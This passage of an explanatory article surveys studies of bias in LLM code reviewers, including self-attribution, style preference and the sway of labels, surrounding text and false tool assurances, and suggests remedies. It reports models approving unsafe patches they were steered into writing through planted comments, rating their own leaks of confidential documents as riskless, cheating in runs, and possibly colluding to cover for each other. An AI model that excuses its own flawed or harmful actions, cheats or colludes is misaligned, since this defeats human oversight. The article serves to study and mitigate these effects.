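- Sometimes the model's own version really is better. If it gives a full refund at exactly seven days and the other version doesn't, the model is right to choose it.

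A model that writes long comments and rates them highly will prefer its own code even if it can't identify the author. Self-attribution bias can occur without a competing version, so it matters most for a reviewer that reads one pull request at a time.

### The same patch in different conversations

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models by having them rate the same piece of work in different parts of a conversation. In the coding tests, a model wrote a patch (a set of edits) for a real bug report, and the researchers collected ratings in three formats:

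- New conversation: a user's message contains the patch and asks for a rating.
- Same turn: the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.
- Later turn: the patch appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.

In one of these tests, the reviewer rated how likely the patch was to be correct, and the benchmark's tests showed which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues summarised the ratings with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and always rating passing patches above failing ones gives 1.

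The AUROC was 0.99 in new conversations, which means the model put about one pair in 100 in the wrong order. It fell to 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn, or about 8 and 11 wrongly ordered pairs in 100. The change of format raised the ratings of failing patches more than those of passing ones. This is the worst pattern for a merge gate, though it may arise partly because good patches already had high ratings and little room to rise. The AUROC of 0.99 suggests that these patches were unusually easy to tell apart, so the drop is more informative than the exact levels.

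To test security, the researchers also planted code comments disguised as maintainers' notes requesting something unsafe, such as a database query that an attacker could manipulate. They kept the patches in which the model had complied, then asked it whether to approve the pull request. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own.

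In a simulated office where Claude Opus 4 could read and send email, some of its actions leaked confidential documents. It sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but 0 when the same leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

The same model rated the same work both times, so a shared misunderstanding can't explain these results. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before rating the risk of its code did not consistently reduce the bias either. The researchers compare the effect to the way people defend decisions they have already made, but leave finding the cause to future work.

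All ten models showed the bias in at least some settings. However, they date from 2025 or earlier, and the conversations were short. A coding agent's session can include hundreds of tool calls, and the experiment doesn't show whether the bias grows or fades over a session that long.

### Why fixed examples hide the bias

The natural test of a reviewer, checking how well it rates old patches with known outcomes, can miss self-attribution bias entirely because the reviewer didn't write those patches.

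Khullar and colleagues showed this by having Claude Sonnet 4 rate GPT-5's patches, presented as Sonnet's own work. They used the same formats as before, but the AUROC stayed at 0.99. Across pairs of models, ratings rose most when the writer and the rater were the same model. One exception was a set of fixed scenarios about scam emails and malware warnings, where ratings shifted noticeably even though the rating model had not produced the actions.

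The hidden bias can also lead a team to choose the wrong approval threshold. Suppose failing patches average 4 out of 10 on the fixed examples and passing ones average 9, so the team approves anything rated 7 or higher. If the agent then rates its own failing patches at 7 on average, many of them will be approved, and the team could not have foreseen this from the fixed examples. A better test uses patches the agent has just written. The team gets each patch rated once in the original session and once in a new one, then compares both ratings with the test results.

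The same problem may explain why Song found no significant difference between reviews in the original session and in a fresh one, since the planted errors were not mistakes Opus had just made in the original session. *Cross-Context Review* reports that the fresh session found 40% of critical errors and the original session 32%, but the original session found more of the less serious ones. Song did not test these differences by severity for significance.

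The paper also cites an experiment by Tsui on 14 open models that answer without reasoning first. The models often failed to correct an error in their own answer but corrected the identical error when it came from outside, with an average "blind spot" rate of 64.5%. Tsui's result supports the idea that where a mistake appears in the conversation matters, though models that reason may behave differently.

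### Telling the model who wrote the code

Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written a piece of code hardly changed its ratings, unlike showing the code in the model's own earlier reply. When they put an unsafe patch in a new conversation and changed only the stated author, a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and reached a less reassuring conclusion. Each model received 200 ready-made story elements, such as events and characters, and chose 20 that would work well together. The models then scored each other's selections from 1 to 7. They wrote no text, so a familiar prose style could not affect the scores.

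Without labels, some models scored their own selections higher and others scored them lower. Any general preference disappeared once the analysis controlled for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. But the same selection scored 0.43 points higher on average when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it attributed it to "another language model". All ten judges shifted in this direction. Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's.

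The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and half a point is about 5% of a ten-point one. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the overall score shifted by only 0.2 points out of 10, and feasibility scores moved slightly in the opposite direction. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when told that Claude had written a transcript. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed more favouritism.

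None of the label experiments by Chae and colleagues involved code, where a judge can often check whether an answer is right. Still, a reviewer rarely needs to know which model wrote a change, so a team loses little by leaving that model's name out of the prompt.

### Whether models recognise their own code

The idea that models favour their own work because they recognise it goes back to a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. Without special training, GPT-4 picked out its own news summaries from pairs 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own summaries, the models also came to prefer those summaries more.

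Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, found little sign of this ability with code. They showed five models one solution at a time and asked each model whether it had generated the solution. Only a third of the solutions were the model's own, so a model could score 66.7% by always answering no. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 65.7% on one benchmark in almost this way, and GPT-5 never claimed a single solution. The researchers therefore used a measure that doesn't reward such habits:

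```
balanced accuracy = (share of own solutions claimed
                     + share of others' solutions disclaimed) / 2
```

Chance is 50% however often a model says yes. The results for all combinations of model and benchmark lay between 49% and 58%.

Some models seemed to do much better when they saw two solutions side by side, but most were apparently claiming whichever solution looked more thorough. GPT-5 identified its own code 81.9% of the time against Grok 4 Fast, while always choosing the longer solution would have scored 97.5% on those pairs. DeepSeek-V3, which writes short solutions, was right only about 30% of the time because it usually claimed the other model's longer code. Across 14 combinations of models, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was longer. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) also reports that much of models' apparent ability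 to recognise their own text disappears when the two texts are of similar quality.

Recognition might be stronger in larger models or on longer programs. Most of the models Barkhordar and Thapa tested were small or fast versions, and the solutions on the main benchmark averaged 7 to 20 lines. Training can also teach a model to recognise its own code. Some researchers worry that copies of a model could use this ability to cover for each other on purpose, but that remains a hypothesis.

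### A preference for style

A model that can't recognise its own code may still prefer it. Barkhordar and Thapa gave judges two unlabelled solutions to the same Python problem and asked which was better. They told the judges to consider correctness first and ignore comments and formatting. The table shows how often each judge chose Claude Haiku 4.5's solution over DeepSeek-V3's, before and after a program made the code's style more uniform.

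| Judge | Original code | Normalised code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.2% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.4% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.2% | 43.5% |

Gemini was the only neutral judge, but even DeepSeek chose Claude's solution over its own most of the time. On the original code, Claude chose its own solution about 11 percentage points more often than the other two judges chose it. The gap was just as large on problems where both solutions passed the tests or both failed, so a difference in correctness doesn't explain it.

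Claude Haiku probably favours its own code because it almost always adds a docstring, a short description at the top of a function. When only one of the two solutions had a docstring, Claude chose that one 84% of the time, despite the instruction. It also chose the documented solution 76% of the time when it compared code by Gemini and DeepSeek. It showed no preference for its own code over Gemini's, which also has docstrings.

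To normalise the code, the program removed docstrings, comments and type annotations, gave local variables neutral names and applied one layout. The solutions passed the same tests as before, and Claude no longer chose its own code significantly more often than the others did. However, normalising made 72 pairs identical, and excluding them left only 184, few enough that a small preference could go unnoticed. Even after normalising, a classifier trained for the purpose could identify which model had written which solution in 58% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair of models.

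### How much self-preference is a measurement error

Many studies count a vote as biased when a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) object that a judge that couldn't solve the problem may also be unable to tell which answer is right, regardless of who wrote them.

Their test therefore replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and repeats the vote:

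```
self-preference = P(judge votes for its own wrong answer)
                  − P(judge votes for another model's wrong answer)
```

On one set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own failing solution over a correct one with an average probability of 25.8%. This was 10.3 points higher than for other models' failing solutions, so about 40% of the apparent bias remained after this comparison. For the smaller Qwen2.5-32B, the probability was 15.3%, which was 0.5 points higher than for other models' failing solutions.

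Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to 16 models and nine datasets, repeating the experiments of four earlier studies. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the older method would have measured. When they repeated the experiment on news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's.

On the programming problems, 7 of 11 models still had a statistically significant preference, of 1 to 10 points, for their own failing code. Asking judges to reason step by step before voting reduced the bias in some cases and increased it in others. These were all older models, and part of the remaining preference could be due to style, as with Claude Haiku's docstrings.

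The correction changes the explanation more than the practical problem. If a reviewer approves wrong code because it can't detect the error, the defect still reaches the product, and hiding the author's name won't help.

### Two other ways to measure it

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, measured bias in eight code judges, all now long out of date. Each judge marked Java and Python functions as correct (1) or wrong (0), and tests supplied the true answers. For each judge and each author, the researchers calculated

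```
bias coefficient = (functions judged correct − functions that pass) / all functions
```

A positive value means the judge was too generous to that author. In Java, GPT-4-turbo's value was 0.41 for its own code and between 0.19 and 0.35 for code by the other models. It was the only judge that significantly favoured its own code, but the effect size was negligible.

The study also reports that every judge underrated human-written code, but the coefficient makes this comparison unfair. The researchers kept only human-written functions that passed their tests, and no judge can overrate code that is all correct. GPT-4-turbo accepted 72% of correct Java functions and 50% of wrong ones. At those rates, its coefficient would be −0.28 for any author whose code always works and +0.50 for any author whose code always fails. A judge can also get a coefficient of zero while making errors, because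 wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers that two other models had scored as nearly equal. It tested 20 models, mostly on general writing and questions. Eight chose their own answers more often than the baseline rate, nine less often, and three showed no clear difference. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most biased against its own. So a model won't necessarily favour its own answers.

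However, the baseline comes from the judge's votes between pairs of other models' answers. It measures how often the judge makes the same choice when the answers swap positions, but not whether other judges also prefer the judge's own style. A model that writes in a widely preferred style could therefore appear to favour itself. Barkhordar and Thapa avoid this problem by having several judges rate the same pairs.

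### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on why the verdict is too generous.

| Cause | Remedy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation presents the code as the reviewer's own | A fresh session | The reviewer keeps its tastes and misunderstandings |
| The judge likes the style it writes in | Normalised code | The judge may still misread what the code does |
| The reviewer can't tell that the code is wrong | A more capable model, or tests | Both models may share a blind spot |

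A fresh session is the first thing to try, because it is simple and removes the cause of the largest swings. The code has to be in a user's message. Asking for the review as a follow-up question instead may cost less because the service can reuse its earlier processing of the conversation, but the reviewer has much less to read in a fresh session. Song estimates around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) for the finished work, compared with more than 50,000 for a typical working session.

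A model may judge its own work well on easy cases if the review runs in a separate session. In Ghosh's experiment, a Sonnet judge reading records of finished runs caught all of Sonnet's cheats. Using a different model would also avoid most self-attribution bias, but a team concerned only about that bias doesn't need to pay for a second supplier.

Normalised code is useful when an agent writes several versions of a change and a model picks one. The model can compare the normalised versions, and the team can merge the original of the one it picks. Normalising makes less sense for merge review, where the reviewer sees only one version and needs the comments and variable names. A misleading comment is a defect, and the reviewer can't report it if a program has removed it. Yang, Hu and colleagues made judges choose a winner separately on accuracy, clarity and three other qualities. This reduced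 the bias by 31.5% on average for general answers, but they tested almost no code.

If the reviewer still approves wrong code in a fresh session, the team can try another model, again without telling it who wrote the code. The team can also write tests for any behaviour that both models miss.

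## How information around the code changes the verdict

In the label experiments, a few words about who had written a piece of work changed a model's score. A merge reviewer reads far more text of this kind. Besides the diff, it may get the pull request's title and description, comments in the code, reports from linters and scanners, and the verdicts of earlier reviews. All of these can change its verdict while the code stays the same. Sometimes that change is justified, for example when the description mentions a new refund policy that explains an odd-looking condition. But text that contains no information about the code sometimes changes the verdict too.

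### Willingness and ability

Suppose a reviewer judges 100 defective changes and 100 sound ones, first with a plain prompt and then with one of two additions (illustrative numbers):

| Prompt | Defective changes flagged | Sound changes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60 | 20 |
| With a remark that the author is careless | 75 | 35 |
| With the written refund policy | 75 | 15 |

The remark makes the reviewer more likely to flag any change, good or bad, while the policy makes it better at telling good code from bad. A team that counted only the defects caught would rate the remark and the policy equally. If 100 of every 1,000 changes are defective, as assumed earlier, the reviewer would catch 15 more defective changes with the remark but raise 135 more false alarms.

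The longest prompt in Jin and Chen's overcorrection experiment mostly changed how willing models were to accept code, since several models accepted buggy code less often but also rejected correct code more often.

### One sentence around the same function

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*. They asked eight models whether each of 435 C and C++ functions with a known security flaw, and the fixed version of each, was safe or vulnerable. Only one sentence in the prompt varied, which named an author, described what was at stake, or gave the result of an earlier analysis.

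The table shows the effect on three commercial models. In each cell, the first number is the percentage-point change in the share of vulnerable functions flagged, and the second is the same change for fixed functions.

| Wordings compared | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author is a new junior developer, rather than a principal security engineer | −0.7 / −1.6 | −4.4 / −5.8 | +3.8 / +3.4 |
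| A missed flaw can cause a breach, rather than false alarms cause delays | +13.6 / +18.7 | +21.5 / +21.7 | +19.9 / +20.6 |
| Earlier verdict was "vulnerable", rather than "safe" | +28.1 / +32.4 | −9.3 / −10.9 | +4.3 / +5.3 |

The two numbers in each cell are close. Across all 48 combinations of model and wording, those that flagged one percentage point more of the vulnerable functions also flagged about one point more of the fixed functions. The sentences therefore changed how willing the models were to flag code but barely improved their ability to tell vulnerable functions from fixed ones.

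The difficulty of the test probably explains part of this pattern. Half the functions were vulnerable, so guessing would give 50% precision, and the models' precision stayed between 49% and 55%. A model that can barely tell the two versions apart can only flag more of both or fewer of both. A stronger reviewer might make better use of the same information.

An earlier verdict can also be useful evidence, since a reviewer that is still unsure after reading the code has some reason to trust a scanner. Shahriar and colleagues therefore seem too strict when they argue that a sensible use of the verdict would not add false alarms, because a closer look at sound code would find nothing. But the models also invented flaws to fit their verdicts. When the prompt attributed the code to a security engineer, GPT-5.2 correctly changed nine verdicts from safe to vulnerable but named the real flaw in only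 two of those functions.

The direction of these effects is hard to predict. GPT-5.2 flagged fewer functions when an earlier analysis had labeled them vulnerable. The code author's standing had little net effect on the commercial models but shifted detection by an average of about 18 to 24 points in the five open ones.

The wording about stakes, which a team writes itself, moved every model in the same direction. Mentioning the delays from false alarms cut detection of vulnerable functions by 25 points on average compared with a neutral prompt, while the warning about a breach hardly changed it. A team that wants fewer false alarms should therefore be careful with general remarks about the delays they cause. Cloudflare's approach of listing specific things to leave out may be safer, though this experiment did not test it.

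A merge reviewer often runs after CI, so its input may include the fact that the change passed CI checks. In five of the models, a statement that the code had "passed" the pre-merge security checks changed detection by 4 points on average, compared with 11 points for an explicit verdict of "safe".

### False assurances and false alarms

A bare verdict gives the reviewer nothing to check. A static analyser often makes more specific claims, such as "line 12 checks this index", which the reviewer can compare with the code. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) studied whether models make this comparison.

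Researchers built an analyser for C and C++ that writes notes about each risky operation in a function. A note can give an assurance, which states a condition that holds whenever the program reaches the operation, or raise a concern about something the function doesn't guarantee. Models then judged vulnerable functions and their fixed versions under six conditions: no notes, all the true notes, only the true notes relevant to the fix, only irrelevant true notes, false assurances, or false alarms. False assurances claimed that a vulnerable function contained the missing check, while false alarms claimed that a fixed function lacked a check it had. Reading the function was enough to refute either claim.

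The study covers 916 pairs of functions and 11 model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot. Showing all of the true notes raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points in each of the two configurations tested, which was not statistically significant.

False notes lowered or raised accuracy depending on what they claimed. The model deepseek-chat detected 75% of vulnerable functions with true notes about the relevant operations, but only 64% with false assurances about the same operations. It correctly cleared 67% of the fixed functions with true notes and 79% with false alarms, apparently because the alarms led it to look for the check and it found one.

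Accuracy alone can hide this effect, because a model that flags nearly everything has little room to move. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

```
assurance shift = P(judged safe, given false assurances)
                  − P(judged safe, given true notes)
alarm shift     = P(judged vulnerable, given false alarms)
                  − P(judged vulnerable, given true notes)
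asymmetry       = assurance shift − alarm shift
```

The researchers measured the assurance shift on vulnerable functions and the alarm shift on fixed ones. If models followed both kinds of note equally, the asymmetry between the shifts would be zero. In seven models that the researchers had not used to develop the measure, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The average asymmetry was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). False assurances significantly reduced the share of vulnerable functions detected by four of the seven models, by 13 to 19 points.

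One reason may be that deepseek-chat often didn't check the false assurances. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it in a separate call to check every claim, it refuted 79% of the claims in false alarms and 76% of those in false assurances, so it could usually recognise a false assurance when asked to check. Showing that a check is missing from the code may also be somewhat harder than finding one that exists. In the 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false claim for 48 fixed functions but only 36 vulnerable ones.

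This asymmetry qualifies the conclusion that surrounding text changes only willingness, since a general change in willingness would not produce it. But one of the seven new models, Kimi K2.6, did not show the asymmetry. The study also used short functions in isolation and no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and most models answered without extended reasoning.

Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions. On a second set, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance. It worked better to check each claim in a separate call and then show the reviewer which claims the code contradicted. In a test on 300 new pairs with hypotheses fixed in advance, this raised detection from 54% to 66%. For a second model, qwen-plus,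 the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

For a merge gate, then, a scanner's "no problem here" needs at least as much checking as its warnings. If checking every assurance separately isn't practical, the team can leave the assurances out, though true ones can be useful. When Liu and Gao removed assurances from true, relevant notes, deepseek-chat's detection rate for vulnerable functions fell by 10 points.

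### Choosing between two versions

When an agent writes several versions of a change and a model picks one, their order can also affect the choice. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave judges one correct and one incorrect answer to the same programming task. They attached a short remark to the answer shown first, without changing the code. They tested both orders on two small open models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters. The table shows how often each model chose the correct answer in the code-generation tasks.

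| Remark about the first solution | Qwen3-4B, correct one first | Qwen3-4B, correct one second | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct one first | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 75.4% | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| It is a refined revision | 76.7% | 65.5% | 86.9% | 16.8% |
| It has a confident tone | 76.4% | 66.9% | 92.6% | 8.4% |
| It is long and detailed | 57.6% | 80.2% | 30.4% | 72.1% |

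Even without a remark, Qwen3-4B did better when the correct solution came second, and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did better when it came first. The remarks changed which position each model chose more often. Averaging the two orders removes most of the effect. Qwen3-4B's accuracy stays between 69% and 72% whatever the remark, and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's stays between 50% and 53%, which is close to guessing. As with the security verdicts, the remarks changed the models' choices but hardly changed their ability to judge the code.

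The paper describes the last remark as a long self-justifying note, but the printed prompt only describes the first answer as extended and highly detailed. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how judges respond to an author's actual arguments.

A larger GPT model was also sensitive to the remarks. With the correct solution always first, its accuracy on code generation was 80.0% with no remark, 89.2% with a remark that the solution was refined, and 70.0% with a remark that it was long. The rise to 89.2% does not show better judgement, because a model that preferred the praised answer would also score higher. On tasks where the judge had to pick the correct unit test, a remark about formatting and trivia cut accuracy from 77.5% to 61.0%.

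Agreement between repeated runs doesn't rule out such a bias. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B repeated its code-generation verdict 59% of the time without a remark and 86% of the time with the remark about tone, because it kept making the same biased choice. The small models' figures also call for caution, since Qwen3-4B returned a usable verdict in only about half of the code-generation cases. A team can detect an order effect by asking again with the versions swapped, and can treat a changed answer as a tie.

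### What a reviewer should see

These results seem to favour giving the reviewer only the code. *Cross-Context Review* makes a similar argument, that a session that doesn't know the intent behind the work has to judge the result on its own terms. But a reviewer without the request can't tell whether the code does what somebody asked for. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) calls code a lossy record of intent because the final diff leaves out the constraints and rejected designs that led to it, so the reviewer has to reconstruct them. For this reason, *LAURA* (2025), a system that generates review comments, gives its model the pull request's title and body. A review prompt printed in *AACR-Bench* also includes them.

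More context does not always help. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on 350 pull requests in which people had flagged problems. With the diff alone, the models found 15% to 31% of those problems. All eight did better with a 2,000-token prompt of the diff and a summary than with a 2,500-token prompt that added information on execution, behaviour and tests. Kumar attributes this to attention spread thinly over long inputs, but the second prompt was only a quarter longer, so its content may matter more than its length. Song's experiment, in which withholding the request changed scores by at most 3 points, doesn't settle the question either.

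A team can provide the request without the author's account, or vice versa. The request comes from whoever wanted the change and sets the standard for the code, while the account comes from the agent that wrote the code and may repeat the code's mistake. If the agent misread the refund policy, its description might say "full refund for cancellations more than seven days ahead, as requested", which makes the wrong `>` look right. Several studies from 2026 found that text supplied by a change's author can sway model reviewers. A description may also claim that the code already handles a case. Liu and Gao's models tended not to check assurances of this kind, although the study tested only notes from a tool.

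Some review systems don't check whether a patch does what its description states. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) had no reviewer for this because its repairing agent couldn't fix a mismatch unless someone specified the missing functionality. That makes sense for automatic repair, but at a merge gate a mismatch is worth reporting even if a person has to resolve it.

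### Reading the code before the stated purpose

One way to get both benefits would be to review each change in two passes:

1. In a fresh session, the reviewer gets the diff and access to the codebase, without the title, description, tool reports or earlier verdicts. It reports defects and writes down what the changed code does. For `refund`, it would write "full price back if more than seven days remain, otherwise half".
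2. The harness saves this result, so the second pass can't alter it.
3. The reviewer then gets the original request and compares it with the saved summary. "At least seven days" doesn't match "more than seven days".
4. Last, it gets the author's description and the tool reports, and treats each statement as a claim to check. It may withdraw an earlier finding only by citing a requirement or a line of code.

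Nobody appears to have tested this proposal with a change's stated purpose. In the closest test, which Liu and Gao ran while developing their remedies, deepseek-chat judged a function without the notes and then reconsidered with them. This raised accuracy by 5 points when all the notes were true. Detection under false assurances also rose by 5 points, but checking each claim separately raised it more, and combining the two methods did no better than separate checking alone. Liu and Gao did not include the strategy in their final test.

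A possible drawback of reading the code first is that a reviewer that has just summarised it may interpret an ambiguous request to fit the code. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), reviewers instead read the problem statement and work out what a correct fix would do before they see the diff. That order seems better when the request is precise and comes from someone other than the code's author, while reading the code first seems to offer more protection when the only statement of purpose is the author's own. In either order, the reviewer still sees the comments and names in the code, which also convey the author's view.

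The second pass adds cost, and the first may raise false alarms about requested behaviour. A team could compare both orders with its current review on past changes, counting misses and false alarms separately. The test set should include some changes with confirmed defects and some without. The team should choose the wording on one set of changes and measure the result on another, because Liu and Gao's best instruction lost most of its benefit on new functions.
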